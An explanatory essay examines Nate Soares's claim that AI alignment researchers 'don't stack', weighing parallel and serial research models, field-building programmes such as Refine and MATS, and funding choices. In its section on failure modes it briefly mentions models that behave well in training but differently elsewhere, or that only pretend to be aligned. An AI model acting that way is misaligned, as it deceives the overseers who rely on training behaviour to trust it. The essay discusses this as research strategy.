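# "AI alignment researchers don't (seem to) stack": Nate Soares on whether more researchers mean faster progress

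## What Soares claimed and the evidence he gave

AI alignment is the work of making AI systems reliably pursue the goals their makers intend. In early 2023 the alignment researcher Nate Soares published a short post, "AI alignment researchers don't (seem to) stack", on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, two discussion sites where alignment researchers publish much of their thinking. He argued that adding skilled researchers does not get this work finished much sooner, because each new person able to lead research pursues a new direction. The post drew a long debate in the comments.

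Soares was then handing over leadership of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. MIRI piloted the change from February 2023 and made it official in June, when Soares went from executive director to president and Malo Bourgon became chief executive. According to MIRI's *Our Team* page, Soares is the primary author of most of the institute's agenda on agent foundations, which is theoretical research on what a goal-directed mind is and how one could be safe. Around this time, both Soares and MIRI's co-founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, lost hope in the lines of research they had thought most promising.

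Soares's post is a reason to doubt how much time field-building saves. Field-building means recruiting, training and funding people to enlarge a research field, and its premise is that more people will help. For alignment, that looks like the obvious remedy because the field was so small. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, an essay from March 2023, estimated that it had about 300 researchers worldwide, compared with perhaps 100,000 people working to make machine learning more capable. OpenAI's team for scalable alignment (methods meant to keep working as systems become more capable than their overseers) had about seven members.

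### The terms

Soares says that researchers "stack" if making a team of highly skilled people four times as large lets it finish in about a quarter of the time. For example, if a job needs 100 person-years, or 100 years of work by one person, and the workers stack perfectly, 25 people finish it in four years and 100 people finish it in one.

Work is parallelizable if people can divide it up and do the parts at the same time. Other work needs serial time, meaning calendar time that adding people can't shorten, because each step depends on the one before. Soares had argued in 2022 that alignment needs a lot of serial time, and gave researchers' failure to stack as one of the reasons.

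A research direction is one approach to the alignment problem, with its own concepts and methods. A research leader, whom Soares calls a "visionary", is someone who can start and guide one.

People who discuss the post often use the word "preparadigmatic", which Soares does not. It comes from Thomas Kuhn's account of scientific paradigms. *Pre-paradigmatic*, a glossary page, defines it as the lack of any generally agreed set of concepts, theories and methods with which researchers make progress. *Disagreements about alignment* remarks that the term is common in the community, though one alignment researcher from outside effective altruism reported meeting it almost nowhere else. The term may also be too broad. A later essay, *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, classes a lot of experimental alignment work as normal science, Kuhn's term for research inside a settled framework, and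 treats conceptual work as the harder case. Lacking a paradigm is also different from what Soares claims, which is that the field's leaders don't join forces, since leaders could do that without a paradigm.

### The argument

Soares starts by arguing that the space of possible approaches to alignment is extremely broad and that people's intuitions are thinly scattered across it. He thinks few people have an intuition that leads toward a plausible solution, and most cannot make research progress without one. So when someone with such an intuition does arrive, it will probably lead them to an approach nobody is working on yet.

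Soares argues that a newcomer who starts a new path doesn't shorten the old ones, and the field still waits for whichever path is finished first. He illustrates this with a toy model in which every path takes 30 years. He grants that real paths differ in length, so each extra leader shortens the expected wait at least a little, "but not necessarily very much, and not linearly."

The weakest step in Soares's argument is probably the one about scattered intuitions. Another researcher in the same community guessed that only 10 to 20 people had ever come up with an original approach to alignment, and said that many of them started from similar basic assumptions. If that is right, people who think rather alike still ended up on separate paths, so differences in intuition can't fully explain the separation.

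### The evidence

Soares's main evidence is a list of five researchers who, in his view, do not really speed up one another's work. Yudkowsky spent years on the theory of safe artificial minds. Paul Christiano helped develop the technique of training models on human feedback and later founded the Alignment Research Center. John Wentworth looks for concepts that any capable mind would arrive at, Adam Shimi studies how alignment researchers come to know things, and Vanessa Kosoy builds a mathematical theory of learning agents. Soares sees no synergy between Yudkowsky's programme and Christiano's. He thinks that adding Wentworth does not really speed up either of them, that adding Shimi speeds up none of the first three, and that Kosoy's work does not overlap with that of the other four.

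Soares presents these as his own impressions, repeating "it seems to me" throughout the post, but they match how alignment researchers read one another. An earlier forum post observed that readers classify a new piece of alignment writing mostly by its author and a few keywords, which tie it to a school or laboratory. In complexity theory, the study of how hard computational problems are, readers by contrast hardly need to know who wrote a paper, because its result belongs to one of a few familiar types.

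As a partial exception, Soares says a leader sometimes finds one or two people who see the problem in nearly the same way and can speed up the work. A researcher who writes as Diffractor seems to have done this for Kosoy. Soares thinks such partners, together with operational support and other help, could make a leader about twice as fast. That figure is a guess, and it depends on treating progress as a single line, which Soares calls a simplification.

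One difficulty with the list is that Soares counts as leaders only those who can push in a promising direction, and excludes people doing incremental work. A gifted newcomer who took up Christiano's programme and advanced it could easily be classed as a helper instead of a second leader, and then leaders would fail to stack almost by definition. Soares wrote most of the agenda at MIRI, which Yudkowsky co-founded, but never says whether that made them two leaders in one direction or a leader and a very good assistant. Which directions are promising is also a matter of taste. In an earlier review of current proposals, Soares had argued that the field was neglecting the hard part of the problem, the moment when a system's abilities start to carry over to new domains and its alignment does not. A reader who thinks better of those proposals may see more leaders, and more overlap among them.

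The failed attempts don't have this problem. Soares had tried "a few different ways" to get several people, each capable of leading research, to lead it in the same direction and save a significant amount of serial time, and none worked. These attempts tested the claim directly and are the best evidence in the post. But Soares describes them in a single sentence, without saying who took part, what they tried or how long they kept at it.

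Soares's remaining evidence is historical. He thinks fields often grow this way, with individuals wandering off and later generations following whoever found something good. He cites Newton, Laplace, Hamilton, Einstein and the mathematician Alexander Grothendieck. The pattern seems to him to extend beyond science. In his examples, Napoleon could have won if he had been everywhere at once but never found other generals with the same spark, Bismarck proved irreplaceable, and Steve Jobs never found a worthy successor.

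Soares's claim is narrower than the title suggests. It concerns leaders, and engineers, assistants and operations staff may still be useful. Soares calls it "fine and healthy" for leaders to follow separate paths, one of which may with luck lead somewhere, and doesn't accuse anyone of a mistake. The only worry is how long the work will take. Soares also says that somebody else might succeed at making leaders stack.

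### Rival explanations

Many commenters accepted that alignment researchers work separately but disagreed about what this meant. The bluntest reply was that Soares had held alignment to a standard that no field meets, so alignment is no exception. If 1,000 people can build a nuclear power plant in a given time, nobody expects a million people to build it 1,000 times faster. The commenter said that a manager who quadruples a team has to work very hard to have a hope of halving the time, and may well bring the project to a halt.

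Brooks's law is the older form of this point. Fred Brooks, who managed the development of a large operating system at IBM in the 1960s, wrote in 1975 that adding people to a late software project makes it later. Experienced staff must spend time training the newcomers. Some tasks cannot be divided; Brooks's example was that bearing a child takes nine months, no matter how many women are assigned. The number of pairs who may need to talk also grows much faster than the team, from 10 pairs among five people to 190 among 20.

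This is a fair complaint about the yardstick, since four times as many researchers shouldn't be expected to finish in a quarter of the time. But Soares makes a stronger claim, that a new leader adds almost nothing to an existing leader's speed. The cause is also different. The delays Brooks described arise because everyone is building one product and has to keep agreeing about it. Yudkowsky and Kosoy are building different things, so they would face those delays only if someone persuaded them to build the same thing.

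One commenter also cited big projects as evidence against Soares, recalling cases in which brilliant people had gathered around one problem and succeeded spectacularly. Another replied that people remember the successes, and that for every Apollo there is a Project Orion or a National Aero-Space Plane, which took great effort and never produced a craft that could fly, or a Japanese Fifth Generation computer programme, which the commenter called a total washout. The reply is right about memory but gives Soares's claim little support, because the engineers on those projects could work together on a shared design, and the projects failed because of flaws in the ideas behind them.

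The problem may instead be management. The commenter who raised the power plant also pointed out that a good AI researcher has no reason to be a good project manager, and should either expect many failures before a success or hand the job to someone who knows how to do it. Soares's few attempts fit this account about as well as they fit his own. MIRI said that for many years Soares focused on high-level strategy and research, while Bourgon handled much of the day-to-day running. *Parallelizing AI alignment research* (Kidd, 2023), a memo on how to grow the field, gives the management account some support. It attributes the shrinking of Redwood Research, an alignment laboratory, partly to its failure to train or hire more research managers.

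However, Kidd's examples mostly concern staff who work under a leader, and Soares already agrees that such staff help. Kidd noted that when one new researcher joined MIRI, the institute hired five people at once after a long freeze. A new leader made room for helpers, as Soares would predict. Good management can also settle who does what and keep people talking, but it is less clear that it can get two leaders to share a direction or give one person another's intuition. Nobody in the discussion gave an example of two willing leaders working with an experienced research manager, which would be a better test.

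A different commenter thought alignment researchers fail to stack mostly because of the nature of the subject, but also partly blamed the culture of the forums. Academic researchers have to build on earlier work, the commenter argued, because journals will not publish a slightly more elegant reinvention of a known idea. On LessWrong, reinventing an idea is more fun than building on earlier work and earns more karma, the points that readers award. The commenter thought the field's understanding of agency and predictive systems could have advanced several years sooner if alignment researchers had built on the work of the neuroscientist Karl Friston.

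The problem with this explanation is that incentives also push the other way. Another participant found that most newcomers have research intuitions of their own but believe they must fit somebody else's idea of alignment research to get paid. Researchers have also since converged to some extent. *The Field of AI Alignment*, a later and much more pessimistic post, argues that the large majority now work on problems they chose because they are easy. Even if the post is too pessimistic, it raises a difficulty for the cultural account, because stronger pressure to build on other people's work may gather researchers around whatever is easiest to build on. Soares would probably discount much of that work as incremental.

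The historical comparisons are the weakest part of the case. One commenter objected that Soares assumes the "great man" theory, the disputed view among historians that a few exceptional individuals drive history. Another replied that the theory is probably right in outline, because a few people generate most of the impact. Even if so, this doesn't help Soares much, since an indispensable person may still gain enormously from colleagues. A third commenter had the impression, correctly, that mathematicians greatly amplified both Einstein and Grothendieck. Marcel Grossmann brought Einstein the geometry that general relativity needed, and Jean Dieudonné wrote up Grothendieck's foundations of algebraic geometry with him. It is again unclear whether to call such people second leaders or helpers. The comparison with Napoleon's generals is even less relevant, because a general's difficulty was being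 in two places at once, and a theorem needs proving only once. One reader asked for a better test, which would start from a list of important discoveries rather than famous names and check how people made each one.

The objection that most changes Soares's picture is that earlier researchers' work helps people who start later. Someone who had heard only that machine learning might be dangerous would face a dozen plausible lines of inquiry, such as whether researchers can interpret a model's internals, whether they can stop a model from becoming an agent, and whether some easy trick sidesteps the problem. Each takes time to examine even briefly. Someone who enters later can read what earlier researchers found and, even after disagreeing with half of it, choose a more direct approach. On this view, leaders do help one another, by unintentionally showing how the problem is laid out. Another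 commenter compared the field to a tunnel dug from both ends, where the crews can't see each other for most of the work, which doesn't mean they are failing.

Soares partly concedes this. He remarks in passing that the first generation may not be able to see the workable paths, and that seeing them may take people raised on the partial successes and failures of earlier research. But then earlier researchers would be helping later ones, and only after doing the work and writing it up. That doesn't help leaders already ten years down their own paths, and leaders who start at the same time can't help each other this way.

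## How to estimate whether more researchers would shorten the work

Leaders who never help one another might still shorten the wait, because the field needs only one of their directions to succeed. How much they shorten it depends on how long directions take, how much those times vary and how often directions fail. Nobody has measured these for alignment, but simple arithmetic shows which matter most.

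### Fixed and random finishing times

In Soares's toy model, every research direction succeeds after exactly 30 years, so a hundred leaders finish no sooner than one. Only faster work on an existing direction saves time. If helpers can double a leader's speed, as Soares guesses, the work takes 15 years.

One commenter found the fixed time odd and suggested an exponential distribution instead, under which the chance of finishing in the coming year stays the same however long the work has gone on. If the average is 30 years, that chance is about 3.3% a year, and the probability that a direction is still unfinished after t years is e^(−t/30). The probability that n independent directions are all unfinished is e^(−nt/30), which is also an exponential distribution, with an average of 30/n years. With four leaders, the first success therefore takes 7.5 years on average, even if they never speak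 to one another. The commenter noted that this is exactly as good as working together on one project.

Computer scientists use the same effect. In *Prediction of Parallel Speed-ups for Las Vegas Algorithms*, Truchet, Richoux and Codognet (2012) studied programs that search partly at random, so their running times vary. They ran many copies of a program on separate processor cores until one found a solution. On one puzzle, which asks for a grid pattern called a Costas array, the running times fitted an exponential distribution, and 256 cores needed about 290 times fewer search steps than one core, compared with the 256 times fewer that the formula predicts.

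The formula gives absurd results as the number of researchers grows. A hundred leaders would solve alignment in under four months on average, and a thousand would solve it in 11 days, which isn't enough time to read the literature.

There is some evidence that people solve hard intellectual problems at a steady rate. Bergal's *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* describes a list of conjectures mentioned on Wikipedia, with the dates when mathematicians posed and settled them. As of 2020, the share still open after a given time closely followed an exponential curve with a half-life of 117 years. Bergal warns that people may remember old conjectures mostly because someone solved them, and that especially hard ones may be more notable. Applying the result to alignment raises two further problems. With a half-life of 117 years, the curve would look almost the same even if every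 problem took at least 10 or 20 years to solve. The data also measure time only from when somebody stated a conjecture precisely, and in alignment, reaching a precise statement may be the part that takes longest.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that every direction takes a fixed 20 years plus an exponentially distributed wait that averages 10 years. One leader still takes 30 years on average. Extra leaders shorten the random wait but not the fixed 20 years, so n leaders take an average of 20 + 10/n years, which is 22.5 years for four leaders and 21 for ten. The second leader saves five years, and the tenth saves about six weeks. However many people join, the work never goes more than 1.5 times as fast as it does with one leader.

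Truchet and colleagues derived the general form of this formula and found a case that fitted it, a musical puzzle in which the program had to arrange 700 notes so that every interval between neighbours was different. The shortest run took about 1.1% of the average number of steps. That minimum capped the predicted speed-up at about 91, and 256 cores achieved only 48. With four searchers, a minimum of 1.1% would add only about three months to the 7.5 years, so only a long minimum would noticeably slow a small field.

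Another commenter expected a similar limit and suggested how to tell whether the field is near it. Statisticians often map an unfamiliar space by running several sampling programs in parallel. Each program needs a warm-up period before its results are useful, so beyond some number, adding programs doesn't map the space any sooner. In a research field at that limit, even very productive people would routinely find that someone had already looked at their ideas. The commenter, an outsider to alignment, guessed that the field was nowhere near that point. Soares's observation that newcomers keep opening new directions supports that guess.

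### When most directions fail

All these calculations assume that every direction eventually succeeds. Some commenters thought it more realistic that most directions lead nowhere and that nobody can tell which ones until someone checks. If each direction independently has a 5% chance of working, for example, the chance that at least one of n directions works is 1 − 0.95^n, which is about 23% for five directions and 64% for twenty. The twentieth direction adds about two percentage points.

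In this case, adding people makes a solution more likely but doesn't make it arrive sooner. If each direction takes 30 years, a solution still arrives in year 30, if at all. The higher chance of a solution is a good reason to want more leaders, and Soares does not dispute it. More leaders may also produce a better solution. One commenter simulated a field in which a few directions are worth far more than the rest, and found that the value of the best one tried grew roughly in proportion to the number tried. The same commenter added that Soares's point still holds if every attempt needs a minimum time to produce results.

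However, a higher chance of success also shortens the expected time if failures show up early. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that it takes five years to find out whether a direction succeeds, and that leaders whose directions fail choose new ones. A lone leader with a 5% chance each time needs 20 attempts on average, or 100 years. With twenty leaders working in parallel, there is a 64% chance that at least one succeeds in each five-year round, so they need about 1.6 rounds on average, or just under eight years.

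Several commenters had something like this in mind when they argued for exploring first. Since nobody knows how far along each path a solution lies, they wanted researchers to split up and later gather on whichever path looked best. One commenter would probably have had researchers spread out even if they could stack. Another liked the strategy but worried that Soares's toy model was closer to real life. That worry is reasonable, because if a direction takes 30 years to fail, there may be no time to regroup around another.

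The percentages also depend on the directions failing independently. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) makes this point about safety techniques that developers use together, any one of which would be enough to prevent a disaster. If ten techniques each have a 10% chance of failing and fail independently, the chance that all ten fail is one in ten billion. If they all fail in the same circumstances, the chance is 10%, no better than with one technique.

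Dung and Mai then checked seven alignment techniques against seven ways they could fail. Training on human feedback, training on feedback from another AI, and using a weaker supervisor to train a stronger model are the easiest to adopt, and they share almost all their weaknesses. Six of the seven techniques could fail if models learn to behave well in training but behave differently elsewhere. The exception is Scientist AI, a proposal for systems that explain and predict but pursue no goals. Dung and Mai call the analysis exploratory, and their table records judgements based on the literature, not test results.

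A shared flaw lowers the chance of success more as the number of directions grows. Suppose there is a 50% chance that all the directions rest on the same false assumption, and that each has an independent 10% chance of working if the assumption is true. Each direction then has a 5% chance overall. With twenty directions, the chance that at least one works is 44%, compared with 64% if each had an independent 5% chance. With five directions, it is 20% compared with 23%. Adding more directions can't raise the chance above 50%, because they all fail if the assumption is false.

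This makes the scattering that Soares worries about look more useful, because leaders who start from different intuitions are less likely to repeat one another's mistakes. The scattering would be less useful if many of the people with original approaches started from similar assumptions, as another researcher suspected.

### Serial and parallelizable work

Soares had offered a different kind of model in a 2022 note on differential technological development, the idea of speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones. That model divides the work into pieces instead of counting leaders. Some researchers defended work that makes AI more capable by saying that it advanced alignment even more. Soares answered that such work uses up serial time, which extra alignment research can't replace.

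Soares supposed that alignment needs 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 come in five-year pieces that people can do in parallel, and the other 100 consist of four pieces that each take 25 serial years. In 25 years, 36 people can complete all 180 short pieces, five each, while four others work on the long ones. Forty people can therefore finish in 25 years, and 4,000 people would take just as long. At most 184 of the 4,000 would have anything to do, and after they completed the short pieces in five years, the long ones would still take another 20.

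The same limit applies to computers, where engineers call it Amdahl's law. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (2025) states that the serial part of a computation sets a hard upper bound on how much parallel work can speed it up. In Soares's example, one person would need 1,000 years and no team could finish in less than 25, so the greatest possible speed-up is 40-fold.

Up to that point, though, adding researchers shortens the work proportionally. Ten people need 100 years and 40 people need 25. Soares added that, more realistically, only a tenth of the people would do the parallelizable work correctly, and only half the time. This raises the number of researchers beyond which growth stops helping from 40 to 720. The 2023 field of about 300 would complete 15 useful person-years a year and need 60 years for the 900, while 720 researchers would need 25 years. The numbers are too rough to determine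 how big the field should be, but they show that research on a problem with a serial bottleneck can still be short of people.

The total of 1,000 person-years may be far too low. *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* argues that alignment seems harder than developing steam engines but probably easier than the Apollo programme, which employed about 400,000 people at its peak, and guesses that alignment work is 10% to 20% done. But a bigger total doesn't necessarily mean a longer wait. If the parallelizable part were 100 times larger, 3,600 people working effectively could finish it in 25 years, and the four long pieces would take as long as before.

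Soares used the model to show how much harm losing time could do. If advanced AI is 26 years away, the long pieces finish with a year to spare. If someone's research brings AI two years closer, the long pieces finish a year too late, which Soares called a death sentence, even if the same research completes all 900 person-years of parallelizable work.

The conclusion is correct, but the example is dramatic partly because of the date it assumes. If AI were 40 years away, losing two years would do no harm, and if it were 20 years away, the work would finish too late even without the loss. For someone who thought AI equally likely to arrive at any time between 10 and 50 years from now, losing two years would lower the chance of finishing before AI arrives from 62.5% to 57.5%. That is still a large loss for one line of research to cause, though most research would bring AI closer by much less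 than two years.

The model is useful only if people can tell serial work from parallelizable work. Soares's rule of thumb is that work is more parallelizable the closer it stays to observing existing systems, because many people can make observations at the same time. Soares's clearest example is many researchers studying the first artificial mind with tools good enough to show what it is thinking.

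The steps in finding the right concepts have to happen one after another. Soares thinks something like general relativity is hard to get unless someone withdraws for a few years to rebuild the ideas. Soares also thinks the right concepts often can't be found until a generation has been trained on slightly wrong ones. If alignment needs three rounds of this, Soares doubts that any number of researchers could fit them into five years.

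Soares says a lot of alignment work falls somewhere between serial and parallel. One commenter gave the example of interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. Finding the best way to interpret a type of network may be serial, but many people could then apply the method to different parts of the network at once.

Another commenter objected that all of Soares's examples of serial work came from mathematics and theory, which are unusually serial. The commenter argued that engineering is much easier to do in parallel, which is why technology advances so fast in wartime. The reply was that alignment is not yet an engineering problem, because nobody knows what solving it would involve even in principle. Once somebody works that out, many engineers can help with the details.

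The reply cited MIRI's *From Philosophy to Math to Engineering*, a 2013 essay on how problems move through those three stages. Philosophers argued for centuries about how people can learn what causes what. In the 1990s Judea Pearl and others showed mathematically that people can sometimes infer causes from data without an experiment, and engineers then wrote software that does this in seconds. The example fits the reply well, but not every technology developed in that order. Engineers built and improved steam engines for about a century before Sadi Carnot began the theory of heat engines. They could learn from engines that failed, and people who can safely learn from failures need less theory in advance.

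The same critic argued that giving priority to serial work assumes someone already knows how to allocate researchers to problems. People may need parallelizable research to learn which serial work is worth doing. If someone spends ten years on the wrong concept before starting a 25-year piece, the total is 35 years, and an experiment that exposes the mistake after two years cuts the total by eight. The critic later put this more mildly, saying that the less people know about the right allocation, the less they gain by favouring work that looks serial. That seems right, and it weakens Soares's rule as a guide to which projects matter, but it doesn't shorten the 25-year pieces themselves.

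Serial work may also become more parallelizable. In an earlier debate about serial and parallel work, a commenter pointed out that institutions such as peer review already let many people contribute to naturally serial work, and had helped mathematicians explore new areas quite quickly. Soares's model can't account for this because it assumes the lengths of the pieces are fixed.

### The minimum time

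Which of these models is right depends on the minimum time a direction needs, which is unknown. If there is no minimum, leaders who work separately do as well as a perfectly stacked team, and if the minimum is 30 years, Soares's toy model is exactly right. The figures below extend the earlier illustration to other minimums, keeping the average for one leader at 30 years.

| Minimum time | One leader | Four leaders | Ten leaders | Greatest possible speed-up |
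|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 years | 7.5 years | 3 years | No limit |
| 5 years | 30 years | 11.3 years | 7.5 years | 6 times |
| 10 years | 30 years | 15 years | 12 years | 3 times |
| 20 years | 30 years | 22.5 years | 21 years | 1.5 times |
| 30 years | 30 years | 30 years | 30 years | None |

The minimum also determines whether exploring first can work, because it limits how many rounds of failure fit in before advanced AI arrives.

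Estimates of how long the work will take are little more than impressions. Soares considered even 25 years fast for the kind of conceptual progress alignment needs. One commenter thought that major new fields usually take 30 to 40 years to mature, because young researchers spend the first 20 or 30 following the founders, and couldn't think of any group that had sped this up. The commenter put alignment's age at 10 to 15 years, which would leave at least another 25. But a field's quickest direction may succeed long before the whole field matures. Another commenter expected many new directions to have a decent chance of succeeding well before 30 years, and a third said that machine learning had not needed decades of concept-building to make AI more capable.

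Training on human feedback is a research direction that produced a useful method in about five years. Christiano and others published an influential version in 2017, OpenAI used it in 2022 to make language models follow instructions, and it is now a standard part of how developers train them. But Dung and Mai judge the technique vulnerable to five of their seven failure modes, including models that only pretend to be aligned. So five years may be enough for a direction to produce a useful method, but this example is not evidence that a direction can solve alignment that fast.

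## Choosing between a bigger team, more research directions and more time

A funder has to decide how to spend money without knowing the minimum time a research direction needs. They can hire help for a leader who already has a direction, pay people to start new ones, or fund efforts to delay advanced AI so that everyone has more time.

### A bigger team

In 2023 a LessWrong user accepted Soares's view that the hardest part of alignment is serial theoretical work. The user asked how people could parallelize it anyway, and two people answered.

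One proposal was to protect the leader's time. Assistants can cook, mow the lawn and gather material, and an expert can answer questions that the leader would otherwise spend days looking up. The user who had asked was interested in paying tutors in higher mathematics and computer science to be on call. All of this is fairly cheap, but the gains are limited. A leader who spends half the working week on research can at most double that time by handing over everything else, which is about the speed-up Soares thought helpers could provide. A leader who already spends 80% of the week on research can add only a quarter to that time. Tutors can help a bit more because they also speed up learning, but they can only teach concepts that already exist.

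The other answer was to form small teams, each with a skilled mathematician, programmer, machine-learning theorist and manager. The participant would start a hundred or a thousand of them and assume that perhaps 1% would succeed. The user objected that this was just many serial researchers working side by side, a case Soares had already described.

The same participant suggested that theorists rarely speed each other up because two researchers have to see a new problem in a similar way and get on well. From experience in academia, the participant estimated the odds of this at 1 in 200 to 1 in 1,000, even among competent people interested in the topic. The participant therefore wasn't surprised that about ten new alignment researchers had produced no match. Ten people form 45 pairs, so even at odds of 1 in 200, the expected number of matches is less than a quarter.

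This guess supports Soares when the field is small, but the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of people. Twenty leaders form 190 pairs, which gives about one match at the better odds, while 300 researchers form 44,850 pairs, which gives between 45 and 224 matches. If the guess is roughly right, some people who would stack may already be in the field without knowing each other. Two researchers may have to work together for months to find out whether they stack, so a funder who believes this should probably pay for many short collaborations before paying for a large team.

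Because helpers write papers too, a bigger team can look productive without speeding up the leader's research direction. Changes in how the leader spends the week are a better sign than the number of papers. If the leader spends the hours saved on supervision, the direction advances no faster. If the most capable recruits leave to start their own projects, the funder has paid for new directions, as Soares would expect.

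### More research directions

Adam Shimi, one of the five researchers on Soares's list, had tried to produce new leaders before Soares wrote his post. In 2022 Shimi ran Refine, an incubator for new conceptual approaches at Conjecture, an alignment company in London. Soares would later worry that separate directions don't save time, but Shimi thought the field had far too few of them. No existing approach looked like a full solution, and Shimi believed that hard discoveries usually come from many partial attempts, which somebody may later unify.

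Shimi thought the usual training was part of the problem. Newcomers learned from established researchers and absorbed their assumptions along with the subject. Some also believed they had to know all the earlier literature or master mathematics and philosophy before they could start. People who started on their own got almost no feedback.

Refine paid five people to develop their own ideas from August to October 2022. They spent two weeks on the history and philosophy of science and on what makes alignment hard to study. For the next ten weeks they proposed ideas, discussed the weaknesses with Shimi, and then dropped or developed each idea. Shimi mentored all five as a generalist, to avoid steering them toward any specialist's agenda.

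In *What I Learned Running Refine*, published that November, Shimi scored the programme 0 out of 5 on its original target of producing researchers with radically different agendas. Two participants were pursuing their own ideas, though not ones radically different from established approaches. One was still working out an idea, one had found a neglected opportunity in field-building, and one wanted more training first. All five said they would highly recommend the programme, and together they published about 25 posts.

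Shimi blamed much of the failure on recruitment. Conjecture had advertised on websites and chat groups for effective altruists and LessWrong readers, and the applicants were alike in many ways. There was no chance of getting a linguist or a sociologist. Shimi also thought that each participant fell short on at least one necessary trait, such as the ability to generate ideas or cope with the strain of independent research.

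Conjecture did not plan a second cohort. Pursuing the programme's goal properly would have taken more effort, another programme, MATS, was already training conceptual researchers, and Shimi thought Conjecture's own research on how to approach alignment was more neglected than field-building. Shimi had also come to doubt the goal, because training people to find new directions leaves the hard question of what would solve alignment to the next generation. That is a good objection when time is short, and it applies to most field-building.

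We can't tell from one small cohort whether training produces leaders. If 1 in 20 suitable recruits would go on to start a new research direction, a group of five would include nobody who would do so about 77% of the time. Shimi also judged the results only weeks after a three-month programme, whereas a direction in Soares's toy model is given 30 years.

MATS, a research fellowship based mainly in Berkeley and London, places fellows in streams, each led by one or more mentors with a shared research agenda. Refine was designed to avoid this method. MATS is also much larger than Refine. It received about 2,200 applications and made about 120 offers for its summer 2026 cohort, and moved to three cohorts a year that autumn. As of December 2026, MATS reports that 75% of its pre-2026 alumni work in AI alignment, transparency and security, and that it has produced more than 215 publications over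 four years, with over 17,000 citations.

These figures are impressive, but they measure whether people enter the field and publish, which both helpers and leaders do. Mentors also largely decide which directions fellows learn. In *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships*, Garg collected the projects offered by MATS and three similar programmes in December 2026 and described each one as a bet on how to train the next researchers.

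Even so, a mentor-led programme can produce founders. MATS quotes Marius Hobbhahn, an alumnus who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, as saying that Apollo "almost certainly would not have happened" without MATS. The programme added a track for founders and field-builders in autumn 2026. A funder who wants new directions should ask how many alumni now lead research that their mentors weren't already doing. Refine judged itself by a similar measure and failed, and nobody knows how MATS would score.

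### Recruiting thousands of people

A more ambitious plan is to recruit so many people that some new leaders are bound to appear. One field-builder argued on the Effective Altruism Forum that slow progress was unsurprising when only about 150 people worked full-time on technical AI safety. The field-builder thought the problem probably needed tens of thousands of people for several decades, because thousands of scientists usually try and fail for every one who makes a significant breakthrough.

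*Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* also argues that the field is much too small, but it criticizes the existing research too. It says that many researchers worked on theory with little connection to real models, and that most of the rest did work that was only vaguely related to the problem or would predictably fail on superhuman systems. If so, recruiting ten times as many people in the same proportions would mostly produce more of the same work.

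A critic of the field-builder replied that a company with a hard technical problem gives it to a few very good people with plenty of support, rather than to 10,000 people. The critic thought the psychologist Daniel Kahneman produced more useful insight when he was actively publishing than all of cognitive psychology does now that it chases statistically significant results. Leading alignment researchers had also complained in interviews that newcomers with less background were making their research environment worse.

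The field-builder answered that these problems come from large organisations, and that many small groups could work independently, as start-ups do. The critic doubted this because most newcomers need structure and mentoring and want to belong to a community. Start-ups can also roughly judge their success by the money they make, but alignment researchers have no comparable measure, so the critic expected a bigger community to become more conformist.

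Neither of them mentioned Soares, and the critic's experience seems to conflict with Soares's. The critic thought promising new directions had become rarer during five years of rapid growth. When someone pointed to a surge in research groups and agendas, the critic agreed about the groups but said basically all the agendas were at least five years old. Soares finds that skilled newcomers keep pursuing new directions. Both could be right if hardly any of the newcomers were leaders in Soares's sense, but that would make mass recruitment an inefficient way to find leaders.

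One commenter replied to Soares with a plan for a much larger field, in which 100 small teams would pursue each of 1,000 independent ideas. With four people per team, that would take 400,000 people, as many as worked on the Apollo programme.

The critic's point about distraction seems the most important one for a funder. Research fellowships expect to produce between 2,000 and 2,500 graduates in 2026, many of them junior and in need of supervision. Senior researchers are scarce enough that employers now look for recruits who can work mostly by themselves. If leaders have to supervise new recruits, hiring may slow existing research directions. Paying for research managers would help, since a good manager needn't be a great researcher.

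### What the size of the field shows

The field has grown since Soares wrote. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimates that full-time technical AI safety staff increased from about 300 in 2022 to about 600 in 2025, and non-technical staff, such as those in policy and advocacy, from about 100 to 500. The author estimated each organisation's staff from its website, LinkedIn and published work, and the total may be too low. One commenter noticed that the new count had also raised the figures for earlier years, and suggested that the true number might be 50% to 100% higher. The author replied that part of the change came from the simpler assumption that every organisation had always been its current size.

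This growth can't confirm or refute Soares's prediction that doubling the field won't bring a solution much closer. Nobody knows how much work remains, and nobody can observe how far the field would have got with 300 people.

The count also combines leaders with helpers, and kinds of work that have grown at very different rates. In the 2025 list, the active organisations classed as doing agent foundations or theoretical research have about 12 staff in total. These organisations include Kosoy's CORAL, with two people, and Christiano's Alignment Research Center, with four. The list puts each organisation in a single category, so the 12 excludes theorists at larger laboratories, and it lists MIRI's technical work as closed although a small team remains. But the directions Soares was writing about clearly account for very little of the growth.

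People disagree about who counts as an alignment researcher. In 2026 two safety researchers argued in *PSA* that almost nobody was working directly on aligning superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. The exceptions they listed were the Alignment Research Center, parts of Google DeepMind, some scattered individuals and probably Sequent, a newly announced organisation. A reply, apparently by Christiano, put the number working directly on alignment at a few hundred. That count included people who study how to supervise, interpret and test current models, because many of those methods will probably still matter for more powerful models.

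The two sides disagree more about whether current work will succeed on superintelligence than about what that work is. If the reply is right, much of the useful work is experimental and many people can do it at once, so a larger field should help. If *PSA* is right, most of the growth has gone into work that helps only indirectly. Comparisons with other projects don't settle this. In the discussion of the 2025 count, one participant noted that the Human Genome Project had about 3,000 researchers, while Newton worked out the law of universal gravitation alone.

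### More time

In *A note about differential technological development* (2022), which contains the model of 1,000 person-years, Soares concluded that giving up calendar time for parallelizable progress is usually not worthwhile.

In the note, Soares imagined a conscientious researcher who makes AI more capable for the sake of alignment and promises to stop before it becomes dangerous. By then, the researcher says, there will be an artificial mind to study and many more talented people who want to study it. Soares doubted that the pause would last, because other groups would make the same discoveries, researchers publish too much, and security is poor. Even if it lasted a few years, the new researchers couldn't do decades of serial work in that time.

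However, if other groups will soon make the same discoveries, one researcher who holds back now doesn't delay AI by much. Soares partly accepts this, noting that somebody else is likely to have the same mainstream idea a few months or years later. A substantial delay would therefore need many laboratories to hold back together, or governments to make them.

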